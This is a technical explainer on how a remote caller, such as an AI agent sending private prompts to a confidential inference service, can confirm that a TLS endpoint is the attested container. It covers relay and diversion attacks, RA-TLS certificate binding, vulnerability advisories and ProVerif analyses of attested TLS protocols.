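# How a remote caller can know that a network endpoint is the attested confidential container

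## Why are a valid certificate and valid attestation not enough?

Confidential computing runs software inside hardware that stops the computer's operator from reading or changing it. Cloud customers use it to process private data on machines they do not own. Alibaba Cloud, for instance, sells AI inference on this basis. Customers cannot inspect a remote server directly, so they rely on remote attestation. The processor signs a statement about the software it has loaded, and the customer checks the signature and compares the statement with a list of trusted software. The customer then sends the private data over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https, which encrypts the connection and authenticates the server through a certificate.

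A certification authority issues a certificate to vouch that a public key belongs to a name. The certificate does not identify the software running behind that name. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), notes that a compromised server can still present a valid certificate. Attestation describes the software on some machine, but does not by itself show that the caller is connected to that machine.

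### A prompt that reaches the wrong machine

Suppose a company serves a language model at https://inference.example from protected hardware. A customer's AI agent sends it prompts containing medical records, and the agent's client requires both a valid certificate and a valid attestation report. An attacker has copied the certificate's private key and altered a routing rule so that connections for inference.example go to an ordinary computer the attacker controls.

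1. The agent opens a TLS connection. The attacker's computer presents the company's real certificate and proves possession of the key with the stolen copy, so the agent's TLS library reports success.
2. The agent sends a random number and asks for an attestation report that contains it. The attacker's computer forwards the request to the genuine service, as any customer could, and receives a genuine report.
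3. The attacker's computer passes the report back. The hardware signature is valid, the software is on the approved list and the random number matches.
4. The agent sends its prompt. The attacker's computer decrypts it, keeps a copy, forwards it to the genuine service over a second TLS connection and returns the model's real answer.

The agent gets the answer it asked for, with no sign of trouble. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay, more commonly known as a relay attack. The paper's baseline attacker can redirect the client's traffic and call the genuine service through its ordinary interface; the paper treats stolen credentials separately. The attacker doesn't have to break into the protected hardware or forge a signature. The attestation report is true, but it contains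 nothing about the connection over which it arrived. Mihalcea and colleagues cite CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as a high-severity case in which the report was not linked to the connection.

### The guest and its evidence

In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor isolates memory and execution so that outside software, including the host's operating system and hypervisor, cannot read or alter what is inside. Some TEEs hold only a selected part of an application. Others, built on hardware technologies such as AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA and Hygon CSV, hold a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing programs can move into them without a redesign.

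Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its smallest unit is the pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address. Ordinary pods share the kernel of the machine that hosts them, and an administrator of that machine can read their memory. A confidential pod runs inside a TEE in its own virtual machine, called the guest. In Red Hat's trust model for confidential pods, which its OpenShift platform supports, the customer does not have to trust the host, the hypervisor or the cluster's operators.

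Evidence is a hardware-signed statement about a guest. For a confidential pod, it covers the guest image and the initialisation data, which is configuration that the pod's author attaches to the pod's specification. This configuration includes rules on which container images the guest may run, and a policy that can, for example, limit the commands an administrator may execute inside a container.

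The guest downloads its container images after it boots, so it is worth checking exactly which images the image rule allows. A rule that allows only one exact image fixes the program. If the rule allows any image the company has signed, the company can change the program without changing the rule in the evidence.

The guest can write any value to one field of the evidence, the 64-byte report data, which the hardware signs together with the measurements. The field fits one SHA-512 hash or two SHA-256 hashes, so designers usually fill it with a digest of something longer, such as the caller's random number or a public key. The hardware does not check what the bytes represent, so a caller can rely on them only if the measured software would refuse to put a stranger's key there on request. Gu and colleagues guard against this in their prototype by having the server component attest only values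 it has observed itself on a live local connection, never values that a caller supplies.

Measurements do not identify a particular pod. Replicas that start from the same image and configuration produce the same measurements, including a replica that an outsider starts on rented hardware of the same type.

### Who checks the evidence, and when

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. An attester, here the guest together with the hardware under it, produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence by comparing it with reference values, which are the measurements of approved software, and by applying a policy. A relying party uses the result to decide, for instance, whether to send a prompt. One program can have two of these roles. An agent's client that checks hardware signatures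 itself is both verifier and relying party.

The pod can send its evidence directly to the client, which appraises it or forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to an employer running a background check on an applicant. In their alternative, the passport model, the pod sends its evidence to a verifier ahead of time, receives a signed attestation result and shows that result to every client that asks. The client then doesn't have to parse each chip maker's format or contact the verifier, but the result may describe the guest as it was some time ago. The background-check model gives fresher information, but if an outside company runs the verifier, that company learns which clients are talking to which services and when.

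Confidential pods have usually been attested already, but to a relying party other than the remote caller. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide for security engineers, describes Trustee, the verifier of the open-source Confidential Containers project. One Trustee service compares the guest's evidence with reference values, and another, the key broker, releases decryption keys and credentials to the guest if policy allows. This exchange protects secrets on their way into the pod. A remote caller takes no part in it and receives no evidence from it, so a successful start under Trustee proves nothing to the agent calling the pod.

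On either route, an attacker could record a good report and replay it after the software has changed. A signed timestamp would help, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. The common remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number that the appraising party chooses and the attester includes in the signed evidence. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the evidence after the appraising party chose the number. The evidence is still only roughly fresh, because the measurements may date from boot and the guest's state can change just after the signature. Birkholz and colleagues also describe epoch identifiers, which a distributor sends out periodically. Many parties can share them, so the appraising party doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each exchange.

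The random number in the inference.example case was a nonce, and it worked as intended by showing that the evidence was recent. It could not show which computer had passed the evidence on, because the attacker's computer forwarded the nonce along with everything else.

### The TLS 1.3 handshake, message by message

Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, sets out the current rules of the protocol, in a July 2026 revision that remains compatible with the earlier text. When a client with no certificate of its own makes a first connection, the handshake normally runs like this:

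1. ClientHello: the client sends a random value, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and at least one key share. A key share is a Diffie-Hellman public value, X = g^x, where x is a secret that the client has just generated.
2. ServerHello: the server generates its own secret y and answers with the key share Y = g^y. Both sides can now compute g^(xy), which an eavesdropper who has only X and Y cannot. They derive encryption keys from that shared secret and from the messages so far, and everything after this point travels encrypted.
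3. EncryptedExtensions: the server sends the remaining settings.
4. Certificate: the server sends its certificate, usually with the chain that leads to a certification authority.
5. CertificateVerify: the server signs a hash of the handshake up to this point, using the private key that matches the certificate. The hash covers X and Y, so the signature ties the name in the certificate to this one exchange of key shares.
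6. Finished: the server sends a message authentication code over the whole handshake, under a key that comes from the shared secret. A correct code shows that the server derived the same keys as the client. The client replies with its own Finished message and can then send application data.

CertificateVerify shows only that someone with the certificate's private key endorsed the key share Y. The attacker generated a fresh y, signed with a copy of that key, and completed a valid handshake.

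Once the handshake is over, either end can also compute exported keys: secret values for use outside TLS that belong to this connection alone. The formula is

`TLS-Exporter(label, context, length) = HKDF-Expand-Label(Derive-Secret(exporter_secret, label, ""), "exporter", Hash(context), length)`

HKDF-Expand-Label and Derive-Secret are the protocol's functions for deriving other secrets from one secret. The label names the purpose, and the context is any extra data the application adds. The exporter secret depends on the shared secret and on every handshake message from ClientHello to the server's Finished, so the client and server compute the same value without sending it.

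A relay involves two handshakes, one between the agent and the attacker and one between the attacker and the genuine service. Rescorla notes that an attacker can set up session keys with a server, but that those keys differ from the honest client's. The exported values also differ, so evidence containing the value from the service's connection would not match the value from the agent's connection.

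TLS also lets a client resume an earlier session using a secret left over from it, and the server then sends neither Certificate nor CertificateVerify. A resuming client can use early data to put application data in its first message, before the server has replied. A prompt sent this way leaves the client before any evidence about the new connection could exist.

### The certificate key and the key share

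The server uses two private values in the handshake. The certificate key signs CertificateVerify, and the server reuses it on every connection, often for months. The secret behind the server's key share exists for one connection and determines that connection's encryption keys. The older specification permitted either side to reuse a key share. Rescorla's revision forbids this, but for compatibility, implementations must still accept a peer that does it.

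Someone who steals the certificate key can impersonate the server in later handshakes, and Rescorla states that TLS gives no security for handshakes after such a compromise. The key does not decrypt anything, so the thief still cannot read recorded sessions, or read new ones just by listening. If the secret behind a key share leaks, it exposes the one connection it belongs to.

The literature on attested TLS, the family of protocols that combine TLS with attestation, uses "ephemeral key" for two different keys. In ordinary TLS usage, which Gu and colleagues follow, it is the key behind the key share. *Standardization of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) instead calls the key that signs CertificateVerify the "Ephemeral Key", to distinguish it from a long-term key that belongs to the physical machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) does the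 same when describing RA-TLS, which carries evidence inside the server's certificate. A statement that evidence contains a hash of the server's ephemeral key could therefore refer to either key. If it refers to the key that signs CertificateVerify, the evidence is not tied to any single connection.

### The route into the cluster

The attacker in the example altered a routing rule. An attacker can do this at several places between the agent and the pod, some of which decrypt traffic as part of their normal service.

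| Hop | What happens there | Who controls it | Can decryption happen there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | The name inference.example becomes an IP address | The domain's owner, its DNS host and the operator of the caller's resolver | No, but a false answer leads the caller to another machine |
| Cloud load balancer | Connections spread across the cluster's machines | The cloud provider runs it; the service's operator configures it | Yes, if it holds a certificate key for the name |
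| Ingress controller | A proxy in the cluster picks the service that should get the request | Cluster administrators | Yes, in the usual configuration |
| Kubernetes Service | Network rules replace a stable virtual address with the address of one matching pod | Cluster administrators | No, but administrators decide which pods match |
| Host machine | Packets pass to the guest's virtual network card | The cloud provider or the cluster's administrators | Only if TLS has already ended at an earlier hop |
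| Guest | The server program inside the pod receives the request | The pod's author, within the measured image and policy | Yes, inside the TEE |

A load balancer can usually read the hostname from the unencrypted ClientHello, but it has to decrypt the request to route by path or filter by content. Kubernetes clusters therefore usually keep the certificate's private key in a Secret, an object in the cluster's database, and the ingress controller loads it from there. TLS then ends outside the guest, and administrators can read the request as it crosses the rest of the cluster unless it has a second layer of encryption. With TLS passthrough, the intermediate machines forward the encrypted connection unchanged and the guest decrypts it.

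Most of the parties in the table's third column are ones that confidential computing is meant to exclude. An administrator who can read that Secret and edit the Service has both the key and the routing control that the attacker used, without touching the guest's memory. Control of DNS alone can be enough. Public certification authorities issue certificates to applicants who show they control a domain, for example by publishing a value in its DNS records, so someone who has taken over those records can get a new valid certificate without stealing the old key.

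Gu and colleagues define the failure as three events that occur together:

`Win = Accept(receiver) ∧ Send(p) ∧ Recover(p)`

An attack succeeds if the client's checks accept the receiver, the client sends a secret request p, and the attacker recovers p by some route other than the service's authorised output. If several layers of encryption protect the request, the attacker has to defeat all of them. The attack doesn't require an impostor. If a load balancer decrypts the request before it reaches the pod, and the client has accepted evidence from that pod, an attacker who can read the load balancer's memory can recover p.

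Checking the certificate or the evidence more thoroughly does not prevent this while the two checks remain separate. Before the prompt leaves, the client needs proof that the guest it has appraised controls the key protecting its request. It also still needs to check the server's name. Otherwise, in a diversion attack, the connection could end at an outsider's guest that runs identical software and so passes the appraisal. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore want attestation to complement server authentication, not replace it. A sound design must ensure that the environment the caller approves, by name and by software, is the one that receives the caller's plaintext.

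## How does RA-TLS put attestation evidence into a certificate?

RA-TLS, short for remote attestation over TLS, links the two checks through the certificate's key pair. The server generates the key pair inside the TEE, and the hardware signs evidence that includes a hash of the public key. The server then sends this evidence inside its TLS certificate, and the client checks that the hash matches the certificate's public key. This requires no change to the TLS protocol.

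### The original design for SGX enclaves

*Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018) introduced RA-TLS, which was designed at Intel Labs. SGX is an Intel processor extension that protects an enclave, which is part of one application, rather than a whole virtual machine. Intel's development kit already had an attestation protocol, but it gave the two sides only a shared secret, and developers had to build an encrypted channel from that. RA-TLS uses standard TLS for the channel, so developers don't have to build their own.

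The enclave makes a new key pair each time it starts and does not store it. It puts a hash of the public key into a report about itself, and a separate quoting enclave on the same machine checks the report and signs it, producing what Intel calls a quote. The server places the quote in an extension of its certificate. X.509, the standard certificate format, lets anyone define these optional fields under a numeric identifier. The server then signs the certificate with the new private key. No certification authority takes part, because the client's trust comes from Intel's signature on the evidence.

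Knauth and colleagues put the attestation evidence in the certificate rather than in a new TLS extension because common TLS libraries already let an application add its own certificate checks. They built prototypes on OpenSSL, wolfSSL and mbedTLS without modifying any of them.

The prototypes supported two kinds of evidence. With EPID, Intel's earlier scheme, the server sends its quote to Intel's attestation service at start-up and puts the signed reply in the certificate, as in the passport model. With ECDSA attestation, the certificate contains the quote and the chip certificates, revocation lists and patch-level data that a client needs to appraise it. Knauth and colleagues report that a typical HTTPS certificate is around 1,100 bytes, an EPID one around 6,200 and an ECDSA one 11,000 or more. Some TLS implementations reject certificates this large because their fixed buffer is too small.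 Compression roughly halves the size, and a client can also fetch the slow-changing parts separately and cache them.

### The same steps in a guest

COCOON's *RA-TLS (Remote Attestation over TLS)* describes the design in Intel TDX guests. COCOON is a computing network in which clients reach workers through proxies, and both proxies and workers attest themselves. A guest prepares its certificate as follows:

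1. It generates a key pair for Ed25519, a signature scheme with 32-byte public keys.
2. It hashes the public key with SHA-512, which gives 64 bytes.
3. It requests a TDX quote with that hash as the report data.
4. It builds a certificate that is valid for one day, with the quote (about 5 to 10 KB) in one extension and the hashed data in another.
5. It signs the certificate with the new private key.

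On AMD SEV-SNP the steps are the same, except that the processor's security firmware signs the evidence.

A guest is harder to describe than an enclave because its containers are loaded after the virtual machine boots. Unless the evidence identifies the containers as well as the operating system, the client learns only that some program in a known kind of guest endorsed the key. On TDX, the dstack platform handles this with RTMR3, a runtime register that software can add measurements to after boot. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, the guest records a hash of its container configuration in RTMR3 before it generates or receives its TLS keys, so any quote it later requests for a TLS key reflects that configuration. If the guest had the key first, it could obtain evidence for the key and then load a program that the client would have refused.

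SEV-SNP evidence has a separate field for this, HOST_DATA, which the hypervisor fills once, at launch. Kata, which starts a virtual machine for each pod, writes the hash of the pod's policy there, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains. The client needs to know in advance which hash to expect. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) note in *TrustMee* that the verifier Trustee reports only the policy's hash, so a reader can't tell from it which images or commands the policy permits. Their own verification component reads the policy and lists both.

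### A worked example in bytes

Suppose the guest behind inference.example uses a P-256 key, a common choice for TLS certificates. Its public key is a point on an elliptic curve, and each of the point's two coordinates is 32 bytes long.

| Item | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Header that names the algorithm and curve | 26 |
| Marker for an uncompressed point | 1 |
| Two coordinates | 64 |
| Public key as encoded in the certificate | 91 |
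| SHA-256 hash of those 91 bytes | 32 |
| Report data field | 64 |
| Room left in the field | 32 |

*Proposal to Carry Raw Report Data in TEEP Protocol messages*, a posting to an IETF mailing list, gives the same 64-byte limit for SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX. One possible layout is

`report_data = SHA-256(encoded public key) || nonce`

where `||` joins two byte strings and the nonce is 32 bytes long. In SGX, the field forms the end of a 384-byte report body, whose parts the Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev lists. Counting from zero, the hash would occupy bytes 320 to 351 of that body and the nonce bytes 352 to 383.

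A certificate made at start-up cannot contain a client's nonce, because no client has connected yet. The format must then define the other 32 bytes, for instance as zeros, and the client should check all 64 bytes.

COCOON's SHA-512 hash fills the whole field. A designer who wants to add a nonce there has to put it into the input of the hash:

`report_data = SHA-512(public key || nonce)`

This form can cover any number of values, but each needs a fixed length or a length prefix. Otherwise the same input bytes could divide into a key and a nonce in more than one way.

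The guest and the client also have to hash the same encoding of the public key. An Ed25519 public key is 32 bytes in raw form and 44 bytes as encoded in a certificate. COCOON hashes the 32-byte form, so a client that hashed the 44-byte form would reject a legitimate server. Shared formats reduce such mismatches. IANA, which keeps the internet's protocol registries, lists an identifier for Intel evidence in the binary format CBOR, and the entry refers to the Interoperable RA-TLS specification.

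### What the client checks

The client's TLS library receives the certificate during the handshake and calls the application's verification code. Together they need to establish the following, in roughly this order:

1. The server holds the certificate key. The TLS library learns this from CertificateVerify. Without this check, anyone who had once connected to the real server could present a copy of its certificate.
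2. The certificate contains evidence in the expected extension. If a client tolerates its absence, an ordinary self-signed certificate is enough, and anyone can make one.
3. The signatures on the evidence lead to the chip maker's root key. The client must already have that root key from a source it trusts. If it skips this check, or takes the root key from the certificate, an attacker can write any measurements and sign them.
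4. The chip maker has not revoked any key in the chain, and the platform has the required security updates. Skipping this admits evidence from a machine whose protection attackers have already broken.
5. The report data matches the hash of the certificate's public key. Otherwise an attacker can copy the evidence out of the genuine certificate and put it in a certificate for a key of their own.
6. The measurements and configuration match the reference values, and debug mode is off. If the client skips this, an attacker's own program in a genuine TEE passes, since it satisfies every check above.
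7. The evidence is recent enough. A client with no age limit would go on accepting a key long after the guest that made it had shut down.

A developer can easily leave out check 6 by accident. In the design by Knauth and colleagues, the RA-TLS library verifies the evidence, but the application has to compare the enclave's measurement with the expected one. Their sample program does this after the handshake. A developer who installed only the library's check would get an encrypted connection to a genuine enclave running unknown software.

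COCOON makes the comparison during the handshake, under a configurable policy. If the policy's list of permitted measurements is empty, COCOON accepts any measurement. Another setting removes the attestation requirement entirely. A wrong configuration file can therefore disable the check even when the code is correct.

The verification code also has to override the TLS library, which would normally reject a self-signed certificate. COCOON overrides that error and the one for an unrecognised critical extension, but it still refuses certificate chains, keys other than Ed25519 and any unknown critical extension besides its own two. X.509 requires clients to reject a certificate with a critical extension they do not recognise, so software that does not support RA-TLS will refuse the connection rather than ignore the evidence.

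Parsing the evidence is risky because the client has to do it before it knows whether to trust the sender. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues treat incoming evidence as attacker-controlled and run the parsing code in a sandbox, so that a bug in it does not compromise the whole verifier.

### How a container asks its guest for evidence

In a confidential pod, the program that runs the TLS server is usually an ordinary container with no attestation code of its own. Confidential Containers' *Guest Components* describes the services that the guest provides for it. One of them, the Attestation Agent, has modules for the different kinds of hardware, including TDX and SEV-SNP. A small web server at 127.0.0.1, port 8006, passes requests from containers to the agent. That address is local to the pod, so the request never crosses the cluster's network:

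`GET /aa/evidence?runtime_data=xxxx`

The container puts its chosen value in `runtime_data`, and the guest returns evidence that includes it. In the project's example, the reply gives the report data as `eHh4eA==`, which is Base64 for `xxxx`, so the characters went into the field unchanged. A SHA-256 hash in hexadecimal is 64 characters long. If the guest treated it the same way, it would fill the field and leave no room for a nonce, and the client would have to expect those 64 characters rather than the 32 raw bytes.

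To build an RA-TLS certificate, the server program generates a key pair, hashes the public key, sends the hash to this interface and puts the reply in the certificate. The interface is off by default, and the pod's author enables it by adding `agent.guest_components_rest_api=all` to the guest's kernel command line. Confidential Containers' *Get Attestation* includes a security warning about this setting.

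### Why the guest must not sign an outsider's key

An attacker who can choose the value in `runtime_data` does not need to steal a key. Returning to inference.example, the attacker would:

1. Generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and hash the public key.
2. Get the genuine pod to request evidence over that hash.
3. Put the evidence into a self-signed certificate for the attacker's key.
4. Redirect the agent's connections to the ordinary computer.

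The agent's client would find valid signatures, approved software and report data that matches the certificate. The attacker's computer also holds the private key, so it completes the handshake and can read the prompt.

Step 2 could be possible if the service lets callers request fresh evidence over a nonce and copies up to 64 bytes of their choice into the report data. The attacker could then send the hash of a key as the nonce, and the hardware would process it like any other nonce. A bug that makes the server fetch a URL chosen by an outsider could have the same effect, because the request would come from inside the pod and could reach port 8006.

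The server program should therefore compute the hash from a key it generated itself and should not forward a caller's value unchanged. It can still safely include a caller's nonce if it always puts its own public key in the report data too, at a fixed position or as part of the hash.

A careful server program does not help if another pod can produce the same evidence. Confidential Containers uses one generic guest image for many workloads, and by default their measurements can be identical even when their container images differ. An attacker could therefore run their own container on that image, request evidence for any key they choose, and present it as the company's evidence. The project calls this an "evidence factory" attack. *Confidential Containers and the Pitfalls of Runtime Attestation*, a 2023 conference talk by Feldman-Fitzthum, described a related danger in which someone gains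 extra privileges inside a guest and misuses its generic evidence.

Confidential Containers addresses this by making the evidence differ between workloads, for example by putting the public key of the customer's key broker in the initialisation data, which the evidence covers. The client must then require that exact data. An outsider can copy the data, but if it includes a strict image policy, a guest started with it will run only the approved containers.

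### Binding errors in real code

Constellation, a Kubernetes distribution from Edgeless Systems that runs cluster machines as confidential virtual machines, had a flaw in the link between the key and the measurements. Its attestation used a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), which is a security chip or its software equivalent. A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs) and signs statements about them. Cloud guests often need a TPM because they cannot always set the hardware's report data themselves. According to documentation from enclaive, a confidential-computing vendor, AWS and Google Cloud let the user supply this value, but on Azure it comes through a virtual TPM. The hardware evidence can then authenticate the TPM's key, and the TPM has to authenticate the server's key.

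GitLab's *User data in TPM attestation vulnerable to MITM* (2023) records a flaw in Constellation as GMS-2023-409. Constellation tied the hash of the server's public key to the TPM but not to the state of its PCRs, so a client could tell which TPM had endorsed the key but not what software the machine was running at the time. An attacker could intercept a new machine's initialisation, initialise the machine themselves and then pose as a machine still waiting to be initialised. A sufficiently privileged insider at the cloud provider could have used this to add a machine under their own control to a customer's cluster. The flaw affected all versions up to 2.5.1 and had no workaround, but version 2.5.2 fixed it.

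A single signature over both the key's hash and the measurements fixes this kind of flaw. SEV-SNP and TDX evidence is already signed this way, but the client still has to check the field that holds the hash.

Two advisories from August 2026 describe client-side failures in Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute jointly on private data. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes how the platform's agent runs in an SEV-SNP or TDX guest and opens an attested connection to a command-line client. Cocos AI generates its evidence during the handshake, over the server's public key and a nonce from the client. The client therefore has to compare the report data with an expected value, as an RA-TLS client does.

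*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists both advisories. Cocos AI published them on 16 August 2026 with a severity of 9.1 out of 10, and credited Muhammad Usama Sardar and Songbo Bu with finding the flaws. GHSA-4r6g-mp48-j2rw concerns the SEV-SNP path, where the client could accept evidence whose report data was nil, empty or omitted. Such evidence isn't tied to any key, so its signature and measurements can be valid without establishing anything about the server on the connection. Code can fail this way if it skips the comparison when the value is missing.

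GHSA-4px3-wj2x-xx47 covers session misbinding in the TDX verifier path. In a session-misbinding attack, the client accepts evidence from another session as belonging to its own.

Verifiers usually have separate code for each kind of hardware, so a correct check for one chip gives no protection on another. Trustee, for example, treats TDX, SEV-SNP and their two Azure variants as four platforms, according to Sadri Sinaki and colleagues. A useful test for each code path is to present genuine evidence with wrong, empty or missing report data, as well as evidence from a different session. The client should refuse all of it.

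### Reused evidence and a missing name

When every check passes, the client knows that approved software in a genuine TEE endorsed the certificate key, but not that the private key exists only there. Knauth and colleagues rely on people reading the server's source code to confirm that it never releases the key. Sardar and colleagues add that evidence does not show how the guest generated the key. They cite CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors whose random-number instruction could return poor values while reporting success. A guest that relied on those values could produce a guessable key, and its evidence would still be valid. The flaw does not show that any particular attested TLS system was weak.

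The server also obtains the evidence when it makes the key, before the client connects. COCOON reuses the quote because a new one for each connection would add about 50 milliseconds. TDX quotes contain no timestamp, so COCOON relies on the certificate's validity period to limit the evidence's age to one day. But the report data covers only the public key, so anyone who obtained the private key could put the old quote into a new certificate with later dates. COCOON notes that the guest could include a timestamp in the hashed data, which would prevent this if the client checked it.

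Knauth and colleagues warn that an attacker with a compromised platform could send an old revocation list from before the platform was revoked, and they suggest that clients fetch current lists themselves. They also suggest using TLS session resumption to send the large certificate less often. COCOON disables resumption so that each connection goes through verification again, although it caches the results. Neither using resumption nor disabling it produces new evidence for the connection.

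RA-TLS certificates also lack a name that ordinary clients recognise. A browser rejects a self-signed certificate, and when an RA-TLS client accepts one, no outside authority has confirmed the name in it. COCOON's example certificate names "cocoon-worker" as its subject and lists "localhost" among its addresses, which could describe any worker in the network. The agent calling inference.example could establish that it had reached approved software, but not that the company was running it. Knauth and colleagues proposed that a trusted certification authority sign the certificate, including the evidence, to vouch for the domain name as well.

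## What can an attacker do when the evidence names only the server's key?

An RA-TLS client does not learn whose machine the guest runs on, so an attacker can lead the caller to a different machine that also passes attestation. This attack is called diversion. The client also does not learn which TLS connection the evidence belongs to, which makes relay attacks possible.

*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) distinguishes diversion and relay from the replay of old evidence. A nonce prevents replay but not the other two.

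### Diversion to another machine

The attacker needs control of the network path and the attestation key of one machine, which can be anywhere in the world. The attestation key is the private key that signs evidence. Against inference.example the attack would run like this:

1. The agent's client sends a ClientHello and a nonce. The attacker redirects them to a computer of their own.
2. That computer generates a TLS key pair and hashes the public key.
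3. It writes evidence containing the hash, the nonce and the approved measurements, and signs it with the stolen attestation key.
4. It completes the handshake with its own key pair.
5. The client traces the signature to the chip maker, finds the measurements on its list and matches the report data to the certificate. It sends the prompt, which the attacker decrypts.

The attack does not involve the company's guest, and the attacker steals nothing from the company. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere could break the security of every attested TLS connection. Revoking the stolen key stops the attack, but only after the chip maker learns of the theft.

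In a milder form of the attack, the attacker needs no stolen key and redirects the connection to another honest guest running the same software. The prompt reaches a machine the caller did not choose, but that machine's operator still cannot read it unless the software or hardware leaks it.

### Relay of genuine evidence

If the report data contains only the caller's nonce, the attacker needs no key from the guest and can just forward the nonce and return the evidence. The first inference.example attack worked this way, and the attacker used the stolen certificate key only to pass the name check.

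Adding the certificate key's hash makes the attack harder, because the attacker now needs the matching private key. Gu and colleagues describe what happens once the attacker has it:

1. The client sends its ClientHello and nonce to the attacker.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine guest, which returns evidence over the nonce and its own public key.
3. The attacker picks a new secret y′, sends the key share g^y′ in ServerHello, and follows it with the guest's certificate and evidence.
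4. The attacker signs CertificateVerify with the stolen key and sends Finished.
5. Every check passes. The client and the attacker share traffic keys derived from g^(xy′), so the attacker reads the prompt and sends it on to the guest over a second connection.

The design determines how long an attacker has to steal the key. In the Cocos AI version that Miladinovic and colleagues describe, the guest made a new key pair for every connection and hashed it together with the client's nonce, so an attacker had to extract that key during the handshake. An RA-TLS server that keeps one key for a day gives the attacker at least a day, and one stolen key works against every client that connects.

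| Attack | What the attacker needs besides control of the network path | Does the genuine guest take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Relay, evidence over a nonce only | Ordinary access to the guest's attestation service | Yes |
| Relay, evidence over the certificate key | The private certificate key | Yes, if the client sends a nonce |
| Diversion to an honest guest elsewhere | A guest running the same software | No |
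| Diversion with forged evidence | The attestation key of any machine the client accepts | No |

If the client also demands a publicly trusted certificate for inference.example, the attacker needs a key for that certificate too.

### The first formal analysis: diversion

Both published analyses use ProVerif, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol. The modelled attacker can read, block, change and invent network messages, but can break the cryptography or learn a secret only where the model allows it. ProVerif tries to prove that a property holds in every possible run of the model. If it can't, it can often produce a sequence of messages that violates the property.

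*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar and colleagues, AsiaCCS 2026) found diversion attacks on two protocols. The first is Intel's RA-TLS, as defined in the Interoperable RA-TLS specification, which uses what researchers call pre-handshake attestation. The second is an IETF proposal, which the paper calls TLS-a, that uses intra-handshake attestation. In TLS-a, the guest produces its evidence during the handshake, over a nonce from the client. Sardar had reported the problem to the IETF's TLS working group in February 2025. That May, Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues told another IETF group, in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (2025), that TLS-a breaks server authentication.

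In *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, Sardar (2025) assumes that the attacker may learn the certificate key, the attestation key and the machine's own long-term key, and that the connection may use a weak Diffie-Hellman group or hash function. The client starts with correct reference values and the right public keys for the chip maker and the certification authority. The analysis does not cover software that changes after the hardware has measured it.

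| Security goal | Interoperable RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attacker does not know the attestation key or certificate key in use | Holds | Holds |
| The attacker does not know the key that encrypts the client's data | Holds | Holds |
| The client has authenticated the server | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Fails | Fails |
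| Client and server agree on all attestation and TLS parameters | Fails | Fails |

The passing results are conditional. For example, the goal for the client's encryption key does not have to hold if an attestation key or certificate key has leaked, or if the cryptography is weak. The goal that evidence belongs to the connection has no exceptions, so a protocol can meet the first goal and fail the second.

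Server authentication fails because both protocols send evidence where TLS would normally send a certified identity, and sign CertificateVerify with a key the guest generated itself. Some designs keep an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence and still check the server's name, as Gu and colleagues note, so Sardar and colleagues' poster is too broad in extending this finding to all attested TLS protocols.

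Sardar also tested five repairs to TLS-a. All five restored server authentication, but four did not tie the evidence to the connection. The fifth, which added a value derived from the handshake's secrets, tied it only partly. Restoring server authentication prevents diversion but leaves relay possible.

### The second formal analysis: relay

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined relay attacks in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, which was accepted for the ESORICS conference. They started with a version of TLS-a that already fixed diversion, so any remaining attack would be a different one. They modeled full handshakes in which only the server authenticates, and they assumed that the attacker can obtain the certificate key.

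They asked whether a client and a guest that hold the same evidence must also share the same connection secret:

`∀ ev, x, y: ClientX(ev, x) ∧ ServerX(ev, y) → x = y`

Here `ev` is the evidence, `x` is a secret that the client holds after accepting it, and `y` is the corresponding secret of the server that produced it. In a relay the client shares its secret with the attacker, so the two differ. The researchers applied the formula to three secrets:

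- **G1, the Diffie-Hellman secret.** This is g^(xy), which the two key shares determine.
- **G2, the client's handshake traffic key.** TLS derives it from the Diffie-Hellman secret and the whole of ClientHello and ServerHello. It encrypts the client's Finished message.
- **G3, the client's application traffic key.** TLS derives it from the Diffie-Hellman secret and every message up to the server's Finished. It encrypts the prompt.

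A design that meets G3 also meets G2, and one that meets G2 also meets G1. A September 2026 draft by Sardar and colleagues gives the results for seven binding values.

| Binding value | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's TLS random value | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2. Separate attestation nonce | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 3. Early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 4. Server's public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
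| 5. Attestation nonce and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 6. Attestation nonce and public key | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 7. Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| The researchers' proposed repair | Holds | Holds | Fails |

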